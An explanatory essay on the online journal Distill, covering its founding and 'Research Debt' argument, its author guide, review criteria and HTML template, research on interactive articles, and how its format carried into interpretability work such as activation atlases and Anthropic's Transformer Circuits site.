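# Distill's guide for authors and the web-native machine learning article

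## Why Distill was founded and what it asked of an article

Distill was a peer-reviewed online journal of machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its articles were web pages, many with diagrams that readers could change and explore. The founding editors, Chris Olah and Shan Carter, worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. They launched the journal on 20 March 2017 with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. Arvind Satyanarayan, who came from data visualisation, joined them as an editor in 2018. The journal has been on indefinite hiatus since July 2021.

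The editors wanted such work to earn academic credit. Carter and Olah's (2017) launch announcement, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning*, observed that the field had plenty of journals and conferences but none devoted to explanations, notation and visualisation. The existing venues worked in PDF, which cannot hold an interactive figure. A researcher who had built one could still get credit by writing a conventional paper around it. The journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, calls these "proxy papers" and criticises them for adding to the author's work and splitting the reader's attention.

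So Distill adopted the formal features of a journal. In *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research* (Nielsen, 2017), posted the same day, steering committee member Michael Nielsen listed these as a serial number, registration with CrossRef (the body through which publishers give papers permanent identifiers) and inclusion in Google Scholar, which counts citations. Distill also introduced a set of tools for building articles and a prize open to work published anywhere, with planned awards of $10,000 each from an endowment of $125,000. By August 2018 the prize had drawn 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, but the committee had made no award.

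Olah's blog on neural networks had drawn more than two million reads, and university courses used some of the posts, yet he worried that explaining other people's discoveries was second-rate work. In the post announcing his move to Distill, Olah (2017) describes the idea of research debt as his response to that insecurity. He also complained that blogs give most of the credit to their owner, which discourages collaboration. A journal could list authors and affiliations at the top and otherwise be unobtrusive.

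### The argument of "Research Debt"

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) made the full case two days after the launch. It starts from technical debt, the programmers' term for writing software quickly now in ways that cause trouble later. Research builds up a similar debt when people publish ideas without digesting them. The essay lists four forms of this debt: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and noise. Raemon later reproduced the list for readers of the AI Alignment Forum in *Distillation & Pedagogy*. The example of bad notation is an old one from physics, where an object with extra electrons has a negative charge. Noise means there are too many papers for anyone to filter or summarise easily, and Olah and Carter think it is the main way experts feel the debt.

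Underneath the metaphor is a small cost model. Olah and Carter call the energy that goes into getting an idea across "interpretive labour". The author can supply more of it, by explaining well, or leave more of it to the readers. Let *a* be the hours that an author spends on explaining an idea and *b* the hours that each reader needs to understand it. With *N* readers the total cost is

*a + bN*

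The total time spent on an article is the author's hours plus *N* times the hours each reader spends, where *N* is the number of readers. Extra work on the explanation therefore reduces the total whenever it saves readers more time altogether than it takes the author.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an article takes 30 hours to write and each of its 99 readers needs 4 hours to understand it, for a total of 30 + 4 × 99 = 426 hours. If the author spends 10 more hours on the writing and this saves each reader one hour, the total falls to 40 + 3 × 99 = 337 hours, a saving of 89. With ten readers the extra work would only break even, and with fewer it would lose time.

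Olah and Carter's model covers a whole field in which everyone both writes and reads. Each of *N* researchers explains one set of ideas and has to understand *N* − 1 others, so one person's load also grows roughly as *a + bN*. With the same invented figures and a field of 100 people, each researcher gets 99 hours back if everyone puts in the 10 extra hours. But a researcher who does it alone loses 10 hours, since the benefit goes to the other 99. The model also offers a reason why fields fragment. As *N* rises, there is too much for anyone to read, and people retreat into narrower specialities.

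The essay's only readership figure comes from Olah's blog, where an average post had over 100,000 readers. Saving each of them one second saves about 28 hours, which the essay rounds to 30. This is persuasive for popular blog posts, but most research papers have far fewer readers, and for a paper with a dozen, the effort of explaining it better may well exceed the time saved. Olah and Carter do not measure *a* or *b* for any article. Eight years later, Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, was still proposing that projects of this kind record how long readers spend on an explanation and how much better they understand the subject afterwards, so that funders would have evidence to base decisions on.

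Olah and Carter argue that a good explanation often transforms the idea, through a better abstraction or a new way of picturing it, and that this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Researchers therefore cannot hand the work to non-experts, such as copy-editors. Nor can one person clear a field's research debt by writing a textbook, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea in the field from scratch.

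Distill (2018), a later editorial on the journal's first year, describes explanations as "interfaces to ideas" and discusses Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article on a standard technique for speeding up the training of models. Goh turned his mental picture of how the technique behaves into a working interactive diagram. In the process he found gaps in his own thinking, particularly about what momentum does to the eigenvalues that govern how fast training converges. This is a single example from the editors who published the article, but it is the right sort of evidence because explaining the technique changed what an expert knew about it.

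Few researchers did this work, which Olah and Carter call distillation. They saw only a minor role for the cynical explanation, that obscure writing makes weak results look difficult. In their experience, plenty of people wanted to distill ideas but had no career path for it, few role models and little hope that colleagues would count it as a research contribution. The journal was meant to fill this gap.

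Distill needed outsiders to take it seriously, and at least one prominent outsider did not. Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, asked in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) whether Distill was independent of the company where its editors worked. He counted 26 bylines across the first ten pieces, 21 of them belonging to Google employees and 12 to editors of the journal. Olah alone accounted for six. Anderson saw a corporate vanity journal with some interesting elements, and he pointed out that machine learning already had journals from IEEE, Springer Nature and others, although none of those could run an interactive figure. His concern about independence was harder to answer. Two months later the editors conceded that conflicts of interest came up often in so small a community, and they set out a formal procedure for bringing in an outside "acting editor"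 whenever an editor was an author or could not be objective. The procedure did not change who was writing the articles.

### The guide, the journal page and the worksheet

People who wanted to write for Distill had three documents to work from. *How to Create a Distill Article* has the least about writing of the three. It is a technical manual for the journal's template, covering HTML tags and page layouts, with some recommendations on drawing software. Its only remark on prose is about citations. Distill used numbered references to keep the text readable, but the guide encourages writers to give the surnames of people whose work they discuss at length, because "the authors are human" and deserve to be associated with their work.

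The guide explains how to build an article's page but includes very little about what might get the article rejected. The editorial policy is on a separate page, *Publishing in the Distill Research Journal*, and the detailed standards are in a worksheet for reviewers.

On the journal page Distill sets the scope as machine learning and names outstanding communication as the mark of its articles. It accepted four types:

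- research, meaning new results of significant interest to the community
- exposition, which takes in reviews, tutorials, primers and perspective pieces
- commentary, such as "Research Debt" itself
- resources and artifacts, for instance datasets and software tools

Authors had to talk to the editors before submitting either of the last two types. No type had a word limit. An article could be whatever length served the reader, though the guide warned that rambling is "an easy failure mode".

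Distill judged every submission on three criteria. An article had to significantly advance the research community's dialogue, either with a new result or with a new perspective on known results. It had to communicate outstandingly well, often with interactive media, though not always. It also needed scientific integrity, which meant that authors had to report their work accurately, give a high-level description that matched the results, and be open about weaknesses. The editors warned that they would reject good articles that other journals might accept.

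Although Distill was devoted to explanation, it also refused anything close to what an author had formally published elsewhere. This rule followed from its founding aim. If Distill had become the place for more accessible versions of papers already published as PDFs, the credit would still have gone to the PDFs.

The worksheet breaks the three criteria into questions. Reviewers first described what kind of contribution the article made, then gave eleven ratings from 1 to 5. Distill froze the worksheet at version 0.3 after a round of public comment. It also recommended that authors use it to judge their own drafts.

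| Criterion | What reviewers rated |
|---|---|
| Advancing the dialogue | Significance of the contributions, in light of the article's length |
| Outstanding communication | Organisation, focus and structure |
| | Writing style, including freedom from needless jargon |
| | Style of diagrams and interfaces |
| | Impact of diagrams, interfaces and other tools for thought |
| | Readability, given the difficulty of the topic |
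| Scientific correctness and integrity | Support for the claims |
| | Critical evaluation of limitations |
| | Ease of replicating or falsifying the results |
| | Citation of relevant work |
| | Intellectual honesty and scientific hygiene overall |

Two of the review ratings cover diagrams. One is for how they look. The other is for how well they help the reader think, and it also covers new abstractions, better notation and analogies, so an article with plain diagrams or none could still score well on it. This second rating turns the claim about transforming ideas into a review question. Reviewers take length into account when rating significance because Distill wanted short articles with a narrow but valuable scope, and these would otherwise score lower than long ones.

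The questions on integrity also focus on the reader. Reviewers had to consider how easily a lay person would understand an article's limitations. For replication, the worksheet's examples include open-source code, interactive diagrams and notebooks (documents that combine text with code the reader can run). Several Distill articles linked their figures to such notebooks, and by August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of the people who viewed those articles. Conjecture was welcome as long as the author labelled it.

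The worksheet is imprecise. It has no description of what separates a 2 from a 4, no weights and no pass mark, so the decision stayed with the editor.

The worksheet refers reviewers to a "forthcoming Distill style guide" for the style of diagrams. There is no sign that this guide ever appeared. Only a plan survives, in Carter (2018), *Proposed Style Guide Articles*, a page on Distill's GitHub wiki dated 29 August. It lists six proposed articles, on subjects such as colour, the control of visual attention and how words and pictures depend on each other. Carter listed himself as the author of the first, on how drawing a diagram differs from writing, and Zan Armstrong, with a question mark, for the one on colour. The other four had no author. Reviewers were thus rating diagrams against a standard that Distill had not written down, in the area where its authors were likely to have the least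 training.

### The hours

On the journal page, Distill's editors judged whether an article suited the journal by whether its authors would put in whatever time an outstanding article needed. "In our experience, this often takes 100+ hours", they wrote. They also expected at least one collaborator to be very enthusiastic about explaining things. Their estimate is consistent with Olah's own experience, as most of his blog posts had taken him between 50 and 200 hours.

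Greydanus (2020), in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, estimated that a Distill article took about twice as long as a conference paper to write, and about twice as long again to get through review. Some of that time went into rereading a textbook, watching a lecture course, working at a whiteboard and, a couple of times, deleting the whole draft and starting over. He imagined explaining his results to a smart undergraduate, rather than to the professor he pictured when writing a conference paper. He told prospective authors that fancy diagrams were optional and that some strong Distill articles had none. Greydanus enjoyed the work and recommended it, but he later joined the editorial team, so he is not a typical author.

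By the reasoning in "Research Debt", 100 hours is little time to spend on an article compared with the time it can save readers. Distill's articles have tens of thousands of readers, according to the journal page, and with 20,000 readers, saving each of them 18 seconds would make up for the 100 hours. However, the author puts in all of the hours, while the readers get the savings. An article in this style also needed, according to Oderinwale, the skills of a subject specialist, a web developer and a visualisation expert, and few researchers have all three.

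## The page that the guide describes

An article in Distill's format is an ordinary HTML file, the kind of text file behind any web page. One line loads a script that typesets the article. Distill's guide goes through the parts of the file, with a snippet of code for each. The small article below uses most of these parts. Its example of bad notation, the negative charge of the electron, comes from "Research Debt".

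```
<!doctype html>
<script src="template.v1.js"></script>

<script type="text/front-matter">
  title: "The Wrong Sign"
  description: "How one choice of notation still costs students time"
  authors:
  - Jane Doe: doe.html
  affiliations:
  - Example University: university.html
</script>

<dt-article>
  <h1>The Wrong Sign</h1>
  <dt-byline></dt-byline>
  <p>Olah and Carter count bad notation as a debt
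  <dt-cite key="olah2017debt"></dt-cite>. Electrons have a negative
  charge.<dt-fn>Franklin chose the signs long before anyone
  knew of electrons.</dt-fn></p>
  <figure class="l-page"><img src="charges.svg"></figure>
  <aside class="l-gutter">Current runs the other way.</aside>
</dt-article>

<dt-appendix>
  <h3>Acknowledgments</h3>
  <p>Thanks to two patient physics teachers.</p>
</dt-appendix>

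<script type="text/bibliography">
  @article{olah2017debt,
    title={Research Debt},
    author={Olah, Chris and Carter, Shan},
    journal={Distill},
    year={2017}
  }
</script>
```

In a real article, the second line gives the full address of the script on Distill's server. When a browser opens the file, the script adds the journal's styling and turns the tags that begin with "dt-" into working parts of the page. Authors could preview a draft by opening the file on their computer, without running a web server. Before publication, Distill applied the script's changes to the file, so readers received a finished page.

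The "front-matter" block holds the title, a description, and the authors and their affiliations, each with a link. The empty byline tag marks where the names go.

Distill required every article to have its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track changes to it. A simple article's repository could contain just one HTML file and its images. Distill ran its peer review in the repositories' issue trackers, so anyone could read Gabriel Goh's exchange with the reviewers of his momentum article. Readers could also see what he had changed in the article since publication. Some readers sent in corrections.

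### Citations and footnotes

Authors add references to the file in BibTeX, a plain-text format that many researchers already use. Each entry has a key, and the author cites it by putting that key in a citation tag, which can hold several keys. The reader sees a number in the text and can hover over it to see the details of the work. If the article has an appendix, the template automatically builds the full bibliography there.

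Distill used numbered citations for readability and because a longer form such as "(Olah and Carter, 2017)" adds little when readers can hover over the number to see the details, though the longer form still helps readers who don't hover.

Wikipedia has similar pop-ups, and its readers seldom use them. In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020) logged how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in spring 2019, excluding editors and bots. Desktop readers kept a reference's pop-up open for more than a second on 1.4% of page views, which was their most common interaction with a citation. They clicked through to a source on 0.56% of page views. The click rate was lower on long pages (0.27%) than on short ones (0.68%).

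Readers of a research article probably check references more often than readers of an encyclopedia. But even at ten times the Wikipedia rate, most visits would not include a single hover over a citation. Readers who never hover and never reach the bibliography see only the researchers named in the text, so Distill's advice to name the people whose work an author discusses at length is more important than its place in the guide suggests.

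Footnotes work the same way. The author wraps the note in a tag where it belongs, and the template replaces it with a number and shows the text on hover. In the example, the reader can find out about Franklin without leaving the sentence, and if the author moves the sentence, the note moves with it.

The appendix comes after the main text. Besides the bibliography, Distill suggested including an acknowledgments section, which could credit software as well as people, and strongly encouraged a section stating what each author did.

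### Widths and margins

Most of the guide's layout instructions concern width. Text sits in a fairly narrow column, and an author who wants an element to be wider, or to sit beside the text, gives it one of these classes:

| Class | Position on the page | Use |
|---|---|---|
| l-body | The main text column | The default for everything |
| l-middle, l-page | Wider than the text | Larger images |
| l-screen | The full width of the browser | An occasional very large figure |
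| "-outset" added to body, middle or page | Slightly beyond the normal edges | Images that should stand out a little |
| l-screen-inset | Nearly the full width | As for l-screen, with a small margin |
| "side" added to body, middle or page | Floats on the right at about half width | Small images and optional text |
| l-gutter | The margin | Notes and asides |

A figure can be as large as its content needs, while the lines of text stay short enough to read comfortably. The margin is for material that readers can skip.

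A phone screen has no room for a margin, so the gutter notes interrupt the main text. In the example, "Current runs the other way" would appear directly under the figure and read like a caption. An author has to write notes that make sense both in the margin and within the main text.

The template has a tag that colours code syntax. Its support for equations was less developed. Distill asked authors to use MathJax or KaTeX, two existing tools for displaying mathematics in a browser, and said it might offer something more structured later.

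### Figures

Distill recommended vector graphics programs such as Adobe Illustrator, Sketch and Inkscape for static diagrams. A vector file stores lines and shapes instead of a grid of coloured dots, so it stays sharp at any of the widths above. For animated or interactive diagrams, Distill recommended D3.js, a JavaScript library that ties the parts of a drawing to data.

The guide also describes a way to combine drawing and code. An author can draw a complicated diagram by hand, label the few parts that need to move, and use D3 to control only those. In the example, Jane Doe could draw the wire and the battery in Inkscape and write code only for the electrons. This saves time because programming a whole diagram from scratch takes much longer than drawing it.

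The guide has no tag for a leading figure, the large and often interactive image at the top of an article, and doesn't advise including one. An author could make one by placing a wide figure before the first paragraph. A later template does make room for one. In *Bringing paper to life*, whose introduction has a section headed "Inspired by Distill", the subtitle appears just below a banner. The leading figure is therefore best understood as a convention of web articles in this style rather than one of Distill's rules.

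### Two versions of the tags

Code copied from the guide today may not work with the later template. The guide documents tags that begin with "dt-", but the later template uses "d-", and some of the names changed in other ways too.

| Part | In the guide | In the later template |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | dt-article | d-article |
| Citation | dt-cite | d-cite |
| Footnote | dt-fn | d-footnote |
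| Code | dt-code | d-code |
| Mathematics | MathJax or KaTeX, added by the author | d-math |
| Title and authors | A script block of type "text/front-matter" | d-front-matter, with the data in JSON |

The two sets of tags are incompatible. A browser displays the contents of any tag it does not recognise, so under the later script Jane Doe's footnote would appear as ordinary text after her sentence, and her citation would disappear.

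A sample page on a Caltech laboratory's website, *a distill-style blog post*, repeats the paragraphs on citations and footnotes from Distill's guide almost word for word, but with the newer tag names. It leaves out the middle-width layout and the side variants. *The Distill Blog Template* (2025) also uses the newer tags and keeps the references in a separate file.

The later template was more demanding to use. Distill built it as a standalone library that would fit any web developer's workflow, and offered a starter kit to authors who didn't have one. The kit uses webpack, which bundles code for the browser, and Svelte, a framework for building interactive components. The editors had used both for their most ambitious articles. The kit takes several installation steps before an author can see a page, and Distill admitted in the instructions that there was not yet much documentation. The old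 guide, which needs only one script tag, is still the easier introduction for a newcomer, although its tags are out of date.

### Whether the format helps readers

The evidence that such pages help readers is indirect. The experiments below tested particular devices or other interactive pages, and none compared a Distill article with the same article as a PDF.

*Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) reprints most of a review that Conlen, Fred Hohman and others had published in Distill the year before. They collected sixty interactive articles, mainly from journalism and education, and looked for research on the techniques used in them. Hohman told Storybench, a site about digital journalism, that the benefit was a "moderate boost in information retention". *ViviDoc* (2026), which presents a system for generating interactive documents, goes further and cites the review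 among studies that "confirm" a significant improvement in comprehension, although the review itself describes the evidence on effectiveness as limited.

One of the better experiments in the review studied a technique from The New York Times in which readers draw the trend they expect before they see the real data. For *Explaining the Gap*, Kim, Reinecke and Hullman (2017) recruited 378 people online and divided them into nine groups. Participants used either charts or text to study how ethnic and income groups in two American states had voted in 2008. After a short unrelated test, they tried to recall the percentages.

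Among people who saw charts, those who predicted some of the values and then explained their errors were 4.08 percentage points closer on each value than those who only looked. Those who predicted without explaining were 2.30 points closer, and those who only typed an explanation of the chart were 3.52 points closer. The differences between these techniques were too small to distinguish from chance, so a plain text box with a question above it may work as well as an interactive chart.

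Kim and colleagues also found limits to the effect. Prediction did not help people who read the data as text, though they still recalled exact values better than the chart groups, by 3.76 points on average. None of the techniques made a difference when people already knew the data fairly well, as with the calories in fast food. This result may matter for a research journal, since many of its readers know the subject.

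There is some evidence specifically for hovering. *Linking and Layout* (Zhi, Ottley and Metoyer, 2019) tested four versions of a New York Times story about immigration with 180 participants. In two of them, hovering over an underlined sentence highlighted the matching part of a chart, and vice versa. These links made readers more engaged, but one measure of engagement was how often people hovered, and underlining a sentence encourages hovering. Readers understood the story better when it was split into slides than when it scrolled down the page, as articles made with Distill's template do.

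The type of control may matter too. Penn State's *Certain interactive tools click web users* reports a series of experiments in which a slider along a timeline was better for memory than the other tools, which included clicking and hovering.

Several experiments come closer to Distill's subject. *Diffusion Explainer* (2023) is an interactive page about how an image generator works, and 44 of 56 participants preferred it to a blog post on the topic. In *Transformer Explainer* (2024), which covers the type of network behind language models, people learned most about the parts with the most interaction. These results are encouraging, but people can enjoy an explanation and feel that they understand it without having learned more. In *exploRNN* (2020), learners used either an interactive lesson on recurrent neural networks, which process sequences one step at a time, or the same text without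 interaction. They rated the interactive lesson 12.71% less difficult. There were signs that it gave a deeper understanding, but the text group may have remembered the terms better, and the researchers suggested that the step-by-step lesson may have created an illusion of knowing.

Two experiments from 2026 had differing results. In *Explorable Proofs*, participants studied mathematical proofs and could call up a worked example for a step. They answered questions more correctly and in more detail than with the baseline, and an instructor more often preferred their descriptions of the proofs. They called up 10.8 examples on average, compared with 2.8 queries with the baseline. The researchers think much of the benefit came from how little effort each interaction took, but they say novelty may also have helped.

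*Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) reports a less favourable result for interactive diagrams. People who used an interactive visualisation of a privacy policy took substantially longer to answer comprehension questions than people who read plain text, without a corresponding gain in accuracy. A version in which graphics accompanied the story as the reader scrolled took about as long as plain text. On comprehension, it matched or beat most of the other formats but did worse than one modelled on nutrition labels.

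Together, the experiments support interaction that takes readers little effort and directs their attention to a particular point. They give much less support to diagrams that readers must figure out how to use on their own. Goh discovered something about momentum while building his diagram, and none of these experiments could detect that kind of benefit to the author.

Readers also have to use the devices. The New York Times has reported that only a fraction of its readers interact with anything beyond the static content. Distill described a scale that ran from reading, through interactive diagrams and notebooks, to new experiments, and the figures in its 2018 update show a quick drop along it. About 3% of readers, or 6,000 people, had opened a notebook, which implies an audience of roughly 200,000 for those articles. That is a good number for a research journal, since those 6,000 people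 were one click away from rerunning a result. But opening a notebook doesn't mean running an experiment in it, and the update doesn't include the number of readers who used the diagrams.

### Phones, accessibility and ageing code

Hovering needs a mouse, but 62% of Wikipedia page views came from the mobile site, where readers had to tap a footnote number to see what it referred to. Only 0.13% of mobile page views led to a click on a source, less than a quarter of the desktop rate. Besides the lack of hovering, small screens and a different kind of reading probably account for some of the gap.

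Accessibility is harder to fix. Conlen and his co-authors called it an open challenge, particularly for articles that combine text with video, sound and moving graphics. A blind reader cannot use a diagram that responds only to dragging, and needs the same information in another form, such as speech or a description. The guide gives no advice on accessibility. The Caltech page warns that citations, footnotes and code display incorrectly for readers who use dark mode.

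Conlen's thesis shows what an interactive article loses on paper. It reproduces the figures from the Distill review as still images, with captions explaining what a reader of the web version could do. One caption refers to a slider that states a theorem in more and more detail, but the printed page shows only one setting. Conlen later built Fidyll, a tool that produces an interactive article, a PDF, slides and a video from a single source file. Authors who plan for this from the beginning don't have to make a separate version for print.

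A PDF from 2017 opens today exactly as it did then, but Conlen and his co-authors warned that changes in web technology could break an interactive article within a few years. At their own magazine, The Parametric Press, they offered each article as an archive file that can replay the page without its original server.

Distill applies the template before publication, so the text and layout of its own articles no longer depend on the script, though the interactive diagrams still depend on their authors' code. Pages on other sites that use the script tag are more at risk, because they need a file from Distill's server every time someone opens them. Distill (2018) described the template as research code and not an official product of Google or any other supporter, so no institution had promised to maintain it. But Distill released the code under the Apache licence, which lets anyone keep a copy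 and repair it.

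## How the format was used in interpretability research

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. A network is made of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers, and each neuron "fires" more or less strongly depending on the input. Most machine learning papers can show in a table whether a new method improves some score, but an explanation has no comparable score. Someone who believes a neuron detects dog heads has to show what makes it fire, and a sceptical reader will want to see far more examples than fit in a PDF.

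The connections between neurons are even harder to show. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), a Distill article, compares understanding a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights (the strengths of the connections) as the machine instructions. A network can have millions of weights, and a single one means little without those around it.

Distill published much of the early work of this kind. *Feature Visualization* (2017) was about generating images that make a chosen neuron fire strongly. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) applied the idea to a whole photograph, using a generated image for each patch to show how the network responded there. The atlas described below used a million photographs instead of one. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. One of CLIP's neurons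 fires for photographs of spiders, for the written word "spider" and for Spider-Man.

### One figure in detail

The leading figure in Carter, Armstrong and colleagues' *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) is a map of one layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "fireboat" and "lemon". They made it in five steps:

1. They ran a million random images from ImageNet, the network's training data, through the network as far as the chosen layer.
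2. For each image they kept the activations at one random patch. These are a list of perhaps 512 numbers that record how strongly each neuron fired.
3. They used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces such lists to two dimensions, to place the million patches on a plane with similar ones close together.
4. They drew a grid over the plane and averaged the activations in each cell.
5. For each average they generated an image that would produce roughly those activations, and put it in the cell.

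Each cell also has a label, the class that it most supports. To find it, Carter and colleagues estimated how much the activations *h* at a patch contribute to the network's score for a class *c*:

*contribution = h · ∇score(c)*

The second term is how fast the score rises as each neuron fires more. They multiplied it by how strongly each neuron fired, summed the results and averaged them over the cell. This is exact for the last layer they mapped but only approximate for earlier ones, where some labels look arbitrary.

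In a middle layer, the top left of the map is full of eyes, fur and noses. Further down are legs and feet, followed by bare ground, sand and then water. The water cells support the labels "starfish" and "sea lion" although they show no animals, so the network uses the sea as evidence for the animals that live there.

Readers can zoom in, move to another layer or pick a class. When they pick "fireboat", cells that contribute little to that class turn transparent. A middle layer then shows separate clusters of windows, cranes and water, which the network later combines. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", and readers who switch to "streetcar" can see what else distinguishes the two classes.

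A printed version would need a separate picture for every pairing of class and layer. Carter and colleagues admit that they "cherry-picked" the close-ups in their fireboat example, and they direct readers to the interactive version for the rest. Readers of a printed version could not check the chosen close-ups against the others.

The atlas makers' choices limit what a reader can explore. UMAP's settings can change the map considerably, and a badly chosen grid can average away something important. Carter and colleagues also tried standard clustering methods in place of the grid and rejected them partly because the resulting images were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". The atlas is easy to read partly because they chose a method for its readability. The article links to notebooks in which a determined reader could try alternatives.

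Researchers got better evidence by using the atlas to make predictions. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they found a detector that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and gums and to the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They then tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and the patches caused the intended mistake about 40% of the time. Patches that an algorithm has optimised to fool a network work far more reliably, but people designed these ones by looking at the atlas.

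The article also went through the journal's review. Carter and Olah were both editors of Distill, so Phillip Isola served as acting editor. The page lists three reviews, one signed by the researcher David Bau.

### The Circuits thread

An activation atlas does not show how neurons combine to produce its contents, according to its makers. The Circuits thread, which began with *Zoom In* (March 2020), studied these combinations. A circuit is a small group of neurons and the connections between them that together do something recognisable, such as detecting a curve. InceptionV1 has about 10,000 neurons, and Distill proposed that a group of people go through them one by one.

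Such work fits poorly into conventional papers because a single circuit is too little for one paper and a whole network is too much. Distill therefore published short articles, each on a single circuit or a small family of neurons, and collected them in a "thread", which it likened to a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays. *Zoom In* set out three claims to be tested in the other articles: that neurons represent meaningful features, that meaningful circuits connect these features, and that the same features and circuits recur in different networks.

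"Curve Circuits", one of the articles with this narrow focus, explains from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then uses the main ideas to build a small network by hand that does the same job. A wrong explanation would probably not have produced a working detector, so the hand-built network is stronger evidence for the explanation than pictures of curves are.

The thread was also an experiment in reviewing, in which interpretability researchers began to move away from formal review while the journal was still running. Distill planned to intersperse the articles with critical commentary by experts in neighbouring fields, but the thread's front page lists nine articles and no separate comments. Anyone could join the discussion on a public Slack channel. The thread's earlier authors decided which new articles to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill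 asked readers to treat the contents as early, exploratory research and said the format might be great or terrible.

### Anthropic's thread

In December 2021, five months into Distill's hiatus, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, including Olah, opened the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website for work on transformers, the type of network behind language models. They explain on its front page that they would previously have submitted such articles to Distill, but instead followed the machine learning researcher David Ha, who made websites for research projects such as *World Models*. They name the activation atlas as a striking example of what interactive articles can do for interpretability. The oldest entry on their list is the original Circuits thread.

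Two of the site's articles show how interpretability researchers later used the format. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for studying attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

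| | Distill | Lindsey and colleagues | Luger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the page | Authors, affiliations, date and permanent identifier | The same, without the identifier | The same, without the identifier |
| Citations and footnotes | Attached to the sentence | Kept | Kept |
| Main figures | Static or interactive, as the author chose | Simplified diagrams, each with an interactive graph | Twenty figures, many of them working parts of the tool |
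| Review | Editor and outside reviewers | No journal | No journal |
| Additions | Code notebooks with some articles | A companion paper on the method | A hosted demo and partly open code |

Readers can follow the 2025 paper without using its interactive graphs. Lindsey and colleagues built a stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and drew graphs of how these features influence one another as the model answers a prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the real model with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The full graphs take time to learn to use, so the paper also presents every key result in a simplified diagram. This seems the right decision given the experiments on interactive articles, in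 which readers gained most when the interaction took little effort.

The figures in *HeadVis* are much easier to learn to use. Readers hover over a word to see which earlier words an attention head attends to. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because it matches rhymes. Luger and colleagues suggest guessing the answer before hovering, which resembles the prediction exercises that improved recall in Kim, Reinecke and Hullman's experiment. However, the article depends heavily on its code. If the scripts stop working, readers will see 20 loading messages, such as "Loading Figure 1…", above the captions instead of the figures.

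Distill's preference for short articles has largely disappeared. The site's July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, has at least 60 figures. Anthropic published a plain-language post, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), on the same day. Distill's founders had wanted the research paper and the good explanation to be the same document. Here they are separate again, although this time the paper is interactive too.

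### Results for a lab meeting

The site also publishes unpolished work. Its first month included a set of videos, and in *Transformer Circuit Videos* Anthropic asks viewers to treat them like talks on early results at a research group meeting, with errors "very possible". The Circuits Updates, which began in May 2023, are a written equivalent. They collect small results from the team, some of which will grow into papers and some too minor to become one. In the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's few minutes of remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". The topics in that issue included a failed attempt to get around a model's safety training. The feed that RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* relays has nineteen updates up to June 2026.

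The reasoning in "Research Debt" about the effort of explaining and understanding supports these deliberately undigested updates, because they are for the fairly small number of researchers who work on the same problems. They may seem contrary to what Distill stood for, since an article there often took more than 100 hours. The drawback comes later, if a newcomer has to piece together the state of the field from nineteen sets of notes.

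### How much credit the format deserves

It is unclear whether Distill's format shaped how this field does research, because the same people worked on both sites. Carter and Olah helped write the activation atlas, *Zoom In* and the 2025 paper on Claude, so their tastes, rather than the template, could explain the resemblance. They might have made interactive figures wherever they published.

There is some evidence that the format no longer depends on the two of them as authors. Neither is an author of *HeadVis* or the July 2026 paper, though Gurnee and colleagues thank Olah for organisational leadership, so the work has not yet continued without him as a manager. Money and staff also matter, since Anthropic can form a team with the different skills that such an article needs. The 2025 paper has 27 authors, and the list of contributions to the 2026 one credits Adam Pearce and Wes Gurnee with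 its interactive visualisations. Distill's example probably made it possible for researchers to publish a map or a graph as a result in its own right and expect colleagues to accept it.

### Selected examples and missing review

A good interactive figure is persuasive, and its makers choose what it shows. Lindsey and colleagues openly acknowledge that they selected their examples. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the paper presents success cases, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". They found signs that the model plans its rhymes in advance in about half of the poems they looked at. They argue that their cases prove only that certain mechanisms exist. That is reasonable, but a reader who has just seen a figure in which Texas is replaced with California may well draw a more general conclusion.

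Part of their defence is that readers can inspect the data. This was a strong reply for the atlas, because anyone could look up the classes the article left out. It is weaker for the 2025 paper. The interactive graphs let readers examine the chosen cases in much more depth, but they don't show what happened with the other three quarters of the prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the method on a new prompt in Claude, because the company does not release the model's weights. The experiments are more convincing than the graphs, because the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them.

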